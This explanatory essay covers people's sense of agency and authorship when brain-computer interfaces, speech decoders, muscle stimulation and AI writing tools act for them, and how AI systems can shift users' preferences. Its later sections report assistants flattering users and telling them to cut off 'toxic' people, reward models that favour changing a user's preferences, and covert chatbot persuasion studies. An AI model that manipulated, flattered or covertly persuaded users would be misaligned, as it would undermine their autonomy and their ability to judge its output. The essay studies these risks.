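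Researchers can also fake the match between what users intend and what the machine does. *Mine Works Better* summarises an experiment in which people steered a robotic avatar by imagining movements. They rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7 when their genuine success rate was 80%, and at 4.6 when the researchers added fake successes to bring the rate to 90%. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* that the sense of agency weakened when the display differed from what the software had decoded. This pattern changed when the altered display corrected an action that the user had controlled badly.

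The most detailed data come from one man with tetraplegia, whose spinal cord injury had paralysed his hands. He had practised for two years with a 96-channel implant in the motor area of his brain. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) cued him to open or close his hand, or to bend or stretch his thumb. Software decoded his command, and electrical stimulation of his forearm could then move his real hand while a screen over it showed a virtual one. In half of the trials, the system was set to produce the opposite movement. After each of 844 trials, he said whether he had felt in control.

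When he could judge only by the screen, he said yes in 93.8% of matching trials and 5.2% of mismatching ones. When he could judge only by the sensation of his moving arm, the figures were 97.5% and 8.8%. Then the researchers let the two sources disagree:

| His real hand | The hand on the screen | He felt in control |
|---|---|---|
| Did what he commanded | Did what he commanded | 100% |
| Did what he commanded | Did the opposite | 68.9% |
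| Did the opposite | Did what he commanded | 52.2% |
| Did the opposite | Did the opposite | 7.6% |

Sensation from the body affected his sense of control more than sight did, but neither fully determined it. This pattern fits the comparator model and Wegner's consistency condition, since both make the feeling depend on a match. Signals from the implant also differed between trials in which he did and did not feel in control. After Serino and colleagues removed the effect of matching feedback, those signals explained at most 3% of the variation in his answers, so a brain recording could not have replaced asking him. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* uses his data again, adds healthy volunteers, and also links the feeling to brain rhythms before the movement.

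Kasahara and colleagues tested whether people feel that an action is their own when a machine acts first. Twelve people tapped a touchscreen as soon as a target appeared, which normally took them about a quarter of a second. Electrodes on the forearm could make the ring finger tap at times the researchers varied, and vibrating motors masked the tingle of the current. After each tap, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they had done it themselves.

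Taps that came up to 80 ms earlier than the person's own would have come still averaged 5.13. At around 160 ms early, the average fell to 1.89. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the ratings. If g is the number of milliseconds gained and A the feeling on a scale from 0 to 1, it amounts to

A = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (g − 77.6)))

which gives 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for 80 ms and 0.20 for 160 ms. People differed, and the single curve accounts for only 56% of the variation in the ratings.

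A second experiment with 12 new people separated the person's contribution from the machine's. Participants rated their agency at 1.1 when they relaxed and let the current move the finger, and at 6.4 when they moved the finger themselves and felt only a tingle. Taps that combined intention and current were rated in between. They came no sooner or later than taps by a relaxed finger, which indicates that the current, not the person, determined when the finger made contact.

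Participants in that task had nothing to decide. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, added a decision by asking 12 people to tap on a green light and hold still on a red one. One device fired at a preset time whatever the person intended. Another fired only when it detected electrical activity in the person's own muscle, and it still made taps about 23 ms faster than unaided ones. Ratings out of 7 were:

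| Device | Green light (tap) | Red light (hold still) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at a preset time | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Fires on the person's muscle signal | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The preset device also tapped on red, so participants got only about half of the trials right. The 6.1 is partly a rating of a device that usually did nothing, which is what the person wanted. Even so, the comparison suggests that a machine sharing a movement can speed up the action without spoiling the person's feeling that it is their own, if the machine waits until the person has begun.

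### Giving a computer an instruction

A person who instructs an AI agent shares no movement with it. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* is the closest laboratory test of this arrangement. The analysis of its main experiment included 47 people, who tried to win points in a simple game. In some rounds they pressed a left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and a character moved that way. In others they could press only the space bar, and the computer picked the direction at random.

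Participants underestimated the gap between their key press and the computer's voice by about 42 ms, the usual sign of binding. They showed no binding between the voice and the character's movement, even when they had chosen the direction. When asked how far they had caused the movement, however, they mostly gave high ratings if they had chosen the direction and low ratings if the computer had. An earlier experiment with 35 people and a less meaningful task also found no binding for the final outcome.

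The researchers conclude that people do not instinctively feel agency over the results of their commands, but can still recognise on reflection that they caused them. The evidence that the instinctive feeling is absent is weaker than the evidence for the reflective judgement. Participants estimated the gap between the computer's voice and the character's movement, neither of which was their own action. The movement also came between half a second and 1.3 seconds after the key press, by which time the binding that Haggard and colleagues measured had largely faded. The lack of binding could therefore be due to the timing and the choice of events as much as to delegation.

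The same paper reviews older experiments with similar results. Coyle and colleagues found that a little computer assistance left people's sense of agency intact, while a lot reduced it even when the assistance helped them reach their goal. Berberian and colleagues found a similar decline with automation in air traffic control. Obhi and Hall had pairs of people produce a tone together, and both partners showed binding. When a computer replaced one partner, the binding disappeared, yet people still claimed to have caused the tone if the experimenters told them they had. This last finding is a reason to be careful with considered judgements too.

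None of these computers resembled a modern AI assistant, which interprets a loose request and may take minutes or hours to deliver the result. Binding fades within a second, so it cannot measure anything on that scale. The finding about specific commands is more likely to carry over. If it does, someone who asks an agent to "patch things up with my brother" should feel less like the cause of the resulting email than someone who dictates it. The operator of MJ Rathbun gave loose instructions and later disowned the result, which fits this expectation, but one anonymous account is weak evidence.

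*Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) reviews 134 papers on people making things with AI, and distinguishes starting something on purpose from operating the means of doing it. A person who delegates keeps the first and gives up much of the second, so experiments on AI assistants would also have to measure the two separately instead of asking a single question about "control".

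### When the feeling and the facts come apart

P6, a participant in the muscle-stimulation study, said of the taps they had rated 7, "I did not notice that I was moved by the EMS" (electrical muscle stimulation). In many of those trials, the stimulation had caused the tap before P6 would have tapped. At the setting the researchers recommend, the current starts 160 ms after the target appears and the finger lands about 40 ms later, which is about 80 ms before the person would have tapped on their own.

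All of Wegner's conditions held. P6 had already resolved to tap, a tap occurred, and the vibrating motors hid the fact that something else had moved the finger. P6 wanted the tap but was mistaken in feeling that they had caused it. If an action is a person's own only when their intention causes it in the right way, this tap is at best a doubtful case. Tanaka and colleagues' red light shows that a device on a preset timer moves the finger whether or not the person has decided to tap, and that people notice this only when they wanted to hold still. In the same way, an AI agent that sends exactly the email Nora had in mind might feel like an extension of her, even if she had no means of stopping it.

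The opposite error appears in the second row of the table for the man with the implant. He formed a command, the software read it correctly and his hand carried it out, so the movement was his by any ordinary standard. But the screen showed a hand doing the opposite, and in 31% of these trials he said he had not been in control. When the screen showed the movement he had commanded and his real hand did the opposite, he claimed control in just over half of the trials. These answers come from one man, and he may not have known which of the two hands the question was about. Still, a false picture was evidently enough to change his answer in both directions.

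The feeling best reflects whether events match the person's intention and expectations. It therefore helps people notice an unwanted outcome, but it is a poor guide to how much the machine contributed to a wanted one. Anyone who controls the display can also strengthen the feeling without giving the person more control, as the robotic avatar's undeserved successes did.

People who feel in control react faster and act more often, according to *Modified sensory feedback enhances the sense of agency*. People who lose that feeling may stop watching. When the preset device kept tapping on red lights, three of the 12 participants in Tanaka and colleagues' study described losing interest in the task, and one said "I just stopped paying attention". If the same happens to people who supervise AI agents, they will be least alert when the software is doing the most, although a brief tapping task is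 only weak evidence of that. Feeling too much in control can also be harmful. Gamblers bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds stay the same.

The feeling of control also affects how people live with their devices. Some people with severe mental illness feel cut off from their own thoughts and actions, and the interviews with implant users show how much losing the feeling of control can hurt. In the second robotic-hand study, volunteers who felt more in control were also more likely to feel that the hand was part of their body, which Caspar and colleagues consider relevant to amputees. Serino and colleagues found that matching sensation from the arm affected how well the implant worked, so good feedback may improve both actual control and the feeling of control.

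The Dublin researchers who ran the computer-instruction experiments suggest adding friction, small obstacles that make people stop and consider their responsibility before a computer acts. Such an obstacle would help Nora if it showed her the email and the recipient's address. A bare "Are you sure?" would help much less. The volunteers who steered the robotic avatar could have reflected at length and still taken credit for successes they had not earned, because nothing showed them which ones those were.

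## When the system completes an intention

A speech brain-computer interface (speech BCI) produces text or a synthetic voice for people who can no longer speak clearly. Electrodes record activity in brain areas that control speech while the person tries to talk, and software called a decoder works out the words. Because the recordings are noisy, the decoder usually also uses a language model, which estimates how likely each word is in its context. The resulting text therefore depends on both what the person tried to say and what people tend to say.

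### How a decoder picks a word

The decoder gives every candidate word a score:

score(word) = P(signal given word) × P(word)^w

P(signal given word) is how probable the recorded signal would be if the person were trying to say that word. P(word) comes from the language model. Engineers choose the weight w, which sets how much the language model affects the score. At w = 0 it has no effect. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives probabilities that add up to 100%.

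In an invented example, a nurse asks Ivo, who is paralysed, whether he slept well, and he tries to say "no". The signal favours "no" by 0.6 to 0.4. The language model favours "yes" by 0.8 to 0.2, because people usually answer such questions politely. With w = 1, the scores are:

- "yes": 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- "no": 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

"Yes" gets 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%, and appears on the screen. "No" wins only if 0.6 × 0.2^w is greater than 0.4 × 0.8^w, which requires 4^w to be less than 1.5, or w to be below about 0.29.

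| Weight w | Probability of "yes" | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | "no" |
| 0.29 | 50% | almost a tie |
| 1 | 73% | "yes" |
| 1.25 | 79% | "yes" |
| 2 | 91% | "yes" |

Real decoders use weights in this range. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) and *ALIGN* (2026) both multiply the logarithm of the brain-signal probability by 0.8 and add the logarithm of the language model's probability, which ranks the candidates exactly as w = 1.25 would. These systems score whole sentences, so the language model has more context than in Ivo's case.

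Ivo could try again. If the decoder pooled his attempts and each one favoured "no" by 0.6 to 0.4, he would need four of them to outweigh the language model at w = 1. If it treated each attempt as a new answer, it would print "yes" every time. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in real recordings, where the best weight for the language model fell and then levelled off as the decoder combined more observations. The researchers also gave the language model a fixed opening line about a patient making a short request to hospital staff. A different opening line would have made different words likely, even with the same brain activity.

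Language models help with decoding. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a Mandarin system got 61.5% of characters right from brain activity alone and 73.1% with a language model, but its speed fell from 56.7 to 49.7 characters a minute. The test was small, and the uncertainty ranges for the two accuracy figures overlap.

Some decoders give the language model a larger role. In *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026), the language model lists the 96 likeliest next fragments of text for each sentence under consideration, and brain activity only selects among them. A word missing from the list cannot appear in the output, however clear the brain signal. *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026) notes that language-model errors can also compound, because the decoder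 predicts each word from the words it has already chosen.

### Whose "yes" is it?

Ivo meant "no". If an action is a person's own only when their intention causes it in the right way, the "yes" is not his answer, even though his attempt to speak triggered it. It is not really the language model's answer either, since the 0.8 is based on how people usually reply, not on how Ivo slept.

Suppose instead that he slept well and meant "yes", but a poor recording favoured "no" by the same margin. All the numbers are the same, and the screen shows the right word. Yet with a signal this weak, the decoder would have printed "yes" whichever answer he meant, so the nurse has learned very little. With a clean signal favouring "no" by 0.9 to 0.1, the decoder would have printed "no" even at w = 1. Whether the device expresses Ivo's intention or only guesses it can therefore depend on how tired he is, even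 if its settings stay the same.

Another approach is to ask whether the user accepts the result. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024), a literature review, describes a proposal by the philosophers Maslen and Rainey that users own the output if they sufficiently endorse it. This suits ordinary conversation, where people often discover what they mean while talking. A user with a "hazy" intention might read a fluent sentence and think, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!"

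Endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks, because seeing the sentence may have led the user to agree with it. The reviewers warn that predictive text could influence how users think and how they see themselves. Endorsement also means little unless the user can refuse. If Ivo can object only by saying "no" through the same decoder, the decoder is as likely to get his objection wrong as his answer.

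Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026), in *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, call the wider problem "agency erosion in translation". Software reduces a rich mental state to a simple signal, and a language model expands the signal into a polished sentence. A pattern linked to frustration might come out as a request for help, a wish to change tasks or a complaint of discomfort. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but records from daily use show that fluent errors occur.

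The best records come from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how he used a speech BCI at home for more than 3,800 hours, chatting with his family and keeping a full-time job. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right. In his own conversations, where he rated each sentence strictly, the results were less tidy:

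| His verdict on 183,060 sentences | Share |
|---|---|
| Entirely correct at once | 53.3% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected by him | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

One sentence the participant rated mostly correct was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". A reader could not tell which words were wrong. Earlier in the trial, researchers tried to establish what he had meant in 1,189 spontaneous sentences by asking him, using the context and examining the decoder's raw output. According to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, they succeeded for 77.8% of the sentences and had no confirmed record of his intention for the rest.

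### Sharing a movement

Cursors and robotic arms raise the same problem in another form. A camera or other sensor can help the machine estimate where the person wants to go, and the system then combines its own command with the decoded one. In the simplest version, engineers call this blending:

movement = (1 − β) × user's command + β × machine's command

Here β is the machine's share of the blended command, between 0 and 1. Suppose the user's brain signal directs a robotic hand left towards a cup at 6 cm per second, and the machine directs it right towards a plate at the same speed. With β = 0.3, the hand moves left at 2.4 cm per second. With β = 0.7, it moves right at 2.4 cm per second, and with β = 0.5 it stops. Blending can therefore produce a movement that neither the user nor the machine specified, whereas a speech decoder outputs one of the candidate words.

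Downey, Weiss and colleagues combined brain control of an arm with computer vision in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (2016). The alternative to such blending is to switch between the user's commands and the machine's. Zeng, Shen and colleagues chose continuous sharing in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020) because earlier user studies had linked switching to frustration and a weaker sense of agency. But switching lets the user notice when the machine takes over, which blending can hide.

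A newer design leaves the steering to the person and the grasping to the machine. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), volunteers steered a robotic arm using sensors on the scalp, while a camera located small blocks and the crosses on which to place them. Whenever the hand came within 2.54 cm of an available block or cross, the arm picked up or put down the block by itself. Each trial required moving one block to one cross:

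| Volunteer | Successful trials without the copilot | Successful trials with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Able-bodied volunteer H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Able-bodied volunteer H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Able-bodied volunteer H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

A separate copilot for moving a cursor improved the paralysed participant's performance about fourfold, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025). The copilot for the block task made that task possible for this person, so it would be odd to describe it only as a loss of control. It still made mistakes about what the participant wanted. In some early trials of a longer task, the arm also used the direction of steering to estimate which block the participant was heading for, and once it picked up the wrong one.

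*Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, an editorial, describes a system in which users either steer robots directly or just name a goal. Automating more of the task reduced the users' workload without making the system less accurate.

### Control over whether, and control over what

van Stuijvenberg and colleagues divide a user's control over a speech BCI into two kinds. Executory control is control over whether and when an output is released. Guidance control is control over what the output says or does. The boundary is not settled: the reviewers also treat the choice of a goal as executory, so that guidance covers only how the system reaches it. Freudenburg, Berezutskaya and Herbert (2024), in *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control*, draw the line closer to the definitions used here.

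A person can have either kind of control without the other. Ivo decided to answer, and nothing came out until he tried to speak, so he had executory control but too little guidance control. The copilot's users had guidance control but not executory control, because they guided the hand to a block but the arm closed on it at a fixed distance whether or not they had decided to take it. Someone whose AI agent sends email without approval also has limited guidance control, through the instruction, and no executory control over a particular message.

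More guidance control can reduce the user's executory control, at least in fast speech. To steer a sentence while it is being produced, a user would need continuous feedback and a very fast decoder. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues point out that this speed would probably require a larger contribution from the language model, which could again move the sentence away from what the user meant. They found few worked-out designs for guidance control. Freudenburg and colleagues mention the practical option of letting users choose a language model with a formal or informal style. A user could also set the weight w, low for medical questions and higher for small talk.

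### What the safeguards cost

A release signal separates speech that the user wants to share from everything else the electrodes pick up. An attempted hand movement can serve as the signal, because the decoder can distinguish it from attempted speech. MIT's *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a Stanford system for inner speech that starts only after the user silently thinks the passphrase "chitty chitty bang bang". A release signal protects private thoughts, but it takes training, adds a step and stops working if illness leaves the user unable to produce it. It also doesn't help Ivo, because he did want to answer.

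Confirmation would help him, as long as he can see the word and has another way to reject it. The man with ALS does this with his eyes. Decoded words appear on a screen as he tries to speak, and he looks at a button for half a second to a second to select it. The buttons let him correct the sentence, rate it, and have a synthetic voice read it aloud.

Waiting for the final text takes longer than pressing the button. With the newer decoder, the median wait after he finished speaking was about 1.8 seconds, of which the language model accounted for 1.6. For sentences of 20 words or more, it was about 5.2 seconds, long enough in a conversation for someone else to start talking. Even so, he averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about 6 or 7 using a head-controlled mouse or a skilled interpreter, so some delay was acceptable.

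Correcting text takes effort as well. He changed 12.7% of the words in the sentences he corrected, but left nearly 48,000 sentences at "mostly correct". Perhaps his listeners understood them anyway or fixing them was too tiring; Card and colleagues do not give his reasons. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, acknowledge the objection that constant checking turns users into supervisors of the software. They suggest that systems should display a confidence level and prompt the user when it is low. After all, interviewed BCI users often could not tell whether they or the machine had caused an error.

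A confidence display can mislead, however, and Ivo's 73% illustrates why. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, tested a scoring rule like the one above on brain recordings of people listening to speech. Adding context raised accuracy on the English recordings from 44% to 59%. They measured confidence as the gap between the two highest scores, and overall a wide gap was a good sign that the answer was right.

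The pattern reversed when the brain signal alone had ranked the correct answer far down the list. When that answer started between 21st and 50th, a wider gap made it less likely that context had moved it to first place. A correct answer that starts so low uses most of the help from context to catch up, so it can win only narrowly, while context can push one wrong answer far ahead of another. Cases where the correct answer started below 20th place made up 46.6% of all remaining errors.

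Zhang and Liu did better by keeping the two kinds of evidence separate. Their system could then offer a short list of answers in 74.5% of cases instead of 56.7%, and 92% of the lists contained the correct answer. For Ivo, the most useful display would show that his brain signal leaned towards "no" and the language model towards "yes".

Undoing an action takes little effort when the result is a draft or a block on a table, although the robotic arm had to wait five seconds before its next pick-up. Undo helps much less once a synthetic voice has insulted a visitor. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues also discuss a veto, which stops a sentence partway. In fast systems, the correction may overlap with the user's next sentence. They suggest matching the safeguards to the situation, with quick speech for getting dressed and careful review for a medical decision. Whether a wrong "yes" legally binds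 the user is a separate question.

### Who feels that a co-written text is theirs?

AI writing tools already offer most of these safeguards, because the user reads a suggestion before accepting it. In *Who Owns the Text?*, 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with help from an AI "coach". The AI offered one short sentence at a time, in grey, and only when the writer asked. Writers had full executory control, because nothing entered the text until they accepted it.

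Their feeling of ownership still fell, by about 1.0 point on a seven-point scale for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter, compared with the unaided email. The work felt easier, and raters judged the quality to be broadly similar. About 30% of the text came from the AI. Each form of help went with a different kind of document, so the effect of AI cannot be separated from the effect of the task. Some people may feel less attached to a business proposal than to an email.

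The comparison of personalised and ordinary suggestions is less confounded because the researchers assigned people at random. Half the participants supplied a sample of their writing, and the software imitated its style. They felt more ownership than the other half (+0.43 points), even though they used about five percentage points more AI text. Personalisation works rather like a better-fitting language model in a speech decoder. It makes the system more likely to suggest phrases the person would have used, but it also makes wrong guesses harder for other people to spot.

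Controls that do nothing can have a similar effect. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, had 18 writers each try one of three versions of an AI writing tool. One version had sliders for "creativity" and "verbosity" and menus for tone and style, none of which changed the output. Five of the six people who used it thought these gave them important control. A novelist in the study recalled a story about pancake mix that supposedly sold better once the instructions told cooks to add an egg, although the mix did not need one.

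The writers also disagreed about what ownership depends on. Non-professionals tended to feel that a text was theirs if the ideas were, while professionals cared more about the words. Several judged ownership by how much effort they had put in, and one said he needed to feel that he had "sweated it out". The study was small, recruited partly from the first author's contacts, and gave each writer only 15 minutes with the tool before the interview, so it is better evidence of the range of views than of how common each one is.

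Carrera and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which found that people feel less ownership of a text when they write less of it, and more when software shows them which parts came from the AI. People were also more willing to claim authorship of a text written with AI help than of one written with another person's help, perhaps partly because a human helper can dispute the credit.

### Does choosing count as writing?

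The good wishes in a birthday card are the sender's, even if the verse came printed. Similarly, if Nora decides to apologise to her brother and picks one of three replies suggested by an AI system, she is the one apologising, although she did not write the sentence. For most messages, this is the kind of authorship that matters. In a poem or a job application that is supposed to show how someone writes, the words matter too, and choosing among finished sentences contributes less.

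Selection can count for more toward authorship when the person also directs and reworks the material. *I'm Very Happy for It to Start Hallucinating a Little Bit* (Sim, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people can feel like authors because they steered the process, kept its important features and transformed what the AI produced. In the paper's own study, 50 people made clay objects about personal experiences while an AI system discussed the work and generated pictures of it. One participant's half-remembered wallpaper pattern turned by accident into a butterfly. The AI placed the butterfly in a garden, and the participant adjusted the scene to match a memory, then added a flower to the clay.

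Participants treated the pictures as provisional and used, changed or ignored them. They could do so partly because they could keep shaping the clay whatever the AI produced. A writer who starts from an AI draft has no independent version to return to. Heavy editing can make up for this, but accepting a sentence because nothing seems wrong with it is closer to approving than to writing. Some tools also shift their users' opinions, and then the writer's standard for judging the draft is no longer independent either.

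How much a choice counts also depends on the options. Nora can reject all three replies and type her own. A person whose decoder offers only the language model's likeliest fragments may find none of them right. They must then pick one or stay silent, unless the system has another input method, such as the letter-by-letter spelling that the man with ALS can use.

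## When the system changes what a person wants

Previews, confirmation and undo let a person compare what a system produces with what they wanted. They stop working as safeguards if the system has changed what the person wants. After a chatbot took her side in the quarrel, Nora dictated a cool email to her brother. A preview would not have stopped her, because the email matched what she wanted that morning.

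### Two routes to a motive

In *Losing Meaning*, Leuenberger (2021) distinguishes direct from indirect ways of changing a person. Direct ways, such as drugs and electrical stimulation, act on the brain physically and bypass the person's thinking. Indirect ways, such as an article or a friend's advice, work through that thinking, so the person has some say in how they change.

In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas illustrate the direct route with an invented patient, Robert, who has bipolar disorder and a closed-loop implant that steadies his mood. He is offered a stressful job in a city far from his family and therapist. Whenever the thought of moving makes him anxious, the implant detects the emotion and calms him. The risks stop bothering him, he takes the job, and his health suffers. Nobody set the implant to favour the job, and it only removed the anxiety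 that would have counted against taking it.

Robert's implant is imaginary, but cruder treatments already change motives, as with the patient who developed a compulsion to shop after deep brain stimulation. Leuenberger retells the case of Sam, who lost his rough edges and his interest in pornographic videos after taking the antidepressant Prozac. The style he had cultivated for years came to seem like an illness. Leuenberger compares this with blaming a bad temper on hunger. That explanation can be a relief, because the temper is then weak evidence of the person's character. Such an explanation is less welcome when it applies to a trait the person valued.

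AI assistants change what a person wants indirectly. They select what the person sees first, as Gmail's ranking did with the message from Nora's brother. They also frame the options. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which Anthropic's Claude labelled people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. Assistants can also simply agree, as Nora's chatbot did. Developers train them partly on human approval, which makes whatever earns approval more common. In the paper's feedback data, conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

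A person's approval is a poor guide to what they originally wanted. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeated choices may reflect an earlier preference, the influence of earlier exposure, or both, and that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. If so, a system that learns from those prompts is learning partly from its own effects on the user.

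### Why satisfying preferences can mean changing them

Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person can be in different states of mind, each with its own scores for what the system does, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The total score for a series of actions is

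R_θ(a₁) + R_θ(a₂) + …

Here R_θ(a) is the score the person gives action a in state of mind θ. The difficulty lies in choosing θ.

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or lets him return to his original state. The two versions of Bob score these actions differently:

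| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system makes two showings. Original Bob would score each at −100, for a total of −200, while converted Bob would score each at 100, for a total of 200. A third method asks Bob for a score at each step. Original Bob then scores the first showing at −100 and converted Bob scores the second at 100, for a total of zero.

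| Whose scores count | Do nothing twice | Show theories twice | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 20 | −200 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is at each step | 20 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is at the end | 20 | 200 | Convert him |

Switching between doing nothing and showing Bob the theories never gives the highest score. But the middle row changes if the system plans one step further ahead, because three steps of doing nothing score 30, while three showings score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Converting Bob lowers the score once and raises it at every later step. This is worthwhile only because the converted Bob rates the theories so highly. If he gave them a score of 10, the later steps would never make up for the initial loss.

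Carroll and colleagues think that real training methods resemble the two riskier rows. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time scores each click by the person's preferences at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to judge a reply after reading it, which is closer to asking Bob at the end. A reply can then score well by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Bob's numbers are made up, so they show only that the incentive can exist. Its strength in a real chatbot depends on how far the chatbot can change people and how much easier to please they become.

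Following the person's earlier preferences has its own problems. If Bob had been a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would win him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives a related warning about systems that hold users to their past preferences while the world around them changes. Earlier preferences can even give the system a reason to change a person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he comes to hate.

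Another example shows that the scores alone cannot settle the matter. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once it has got her moving, she is glad and wants it to do the same next time. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Yet many people who side with Bob's original preferences would side with Diana's later ones, while others would say that the trainer should leave a tired woman alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to determine the right answer from preferences alone, however well a system has learned them.

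The paper compares eight standards, and each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids nearly everything. The most cautious standard allows a system to act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. This standard protects Bob, but it also stops Diana's trainer from ever nudging her.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how far in total, and how fast, a system may shift a person's preferences from how they would otherwise have developed. This would prevent sudden conversions, but it would restrict Diana's trainer as much as Bob's conspiracy theories. Somebody would also have to decide how the preferences of a person who has used the system for years would have developed without it.

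Even without an AI's influence, it is hard to tell a good change of mind from a bad one. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), some participants considered fewer features of each moral dilemma in later sessions. They may have either stopped thinking carefully or worked out what mattered to them.

### How far AI systems move people

The largest test of covert influence by a chatbot suggests that such influence is weak. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified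 chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have swung the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The covert swing can't be distinguished from zero, because its uncertainty range runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

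One reason was that the chatbot had few openings to discuss basic income. It raised the topic in only 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Rarity does not fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

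The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions straight after it. But even among those whose chats had given the covert chatbot an opening in the last day before the survey, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one. The instructions were deliberately restrained, participants knew they were in a study, and the covert chatbot argued for a fixed position, whereas the formal problem concerns systems that learn what each person approves of. So the experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly reverse its users' politics with a line of hidden instructions, but weaker evidence about chatbots in general.

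It is least informative about people like Nora. The covert chatbot's main obstacle was that most users rarely bring up basic income, but Nora brought up the quarrel herself and wanted to talk about it.

When people do engage, AI is very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for a £1,000 prize. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

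The lead seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly that length and speed, it matched debaters who had received extra coaching.

Writing tools can shift people's opinions without presenting any argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that tended to favour one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this happens because writers who see AI suggestions stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and extend the ideas they are offered. A writer can freely accept or reject every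 sentence and still end up adopting the tool's framing of the question.

A change of this kind can last for weeks. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot presented social media favourably became 0.17 standard deviations more positive about it, and an increase of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

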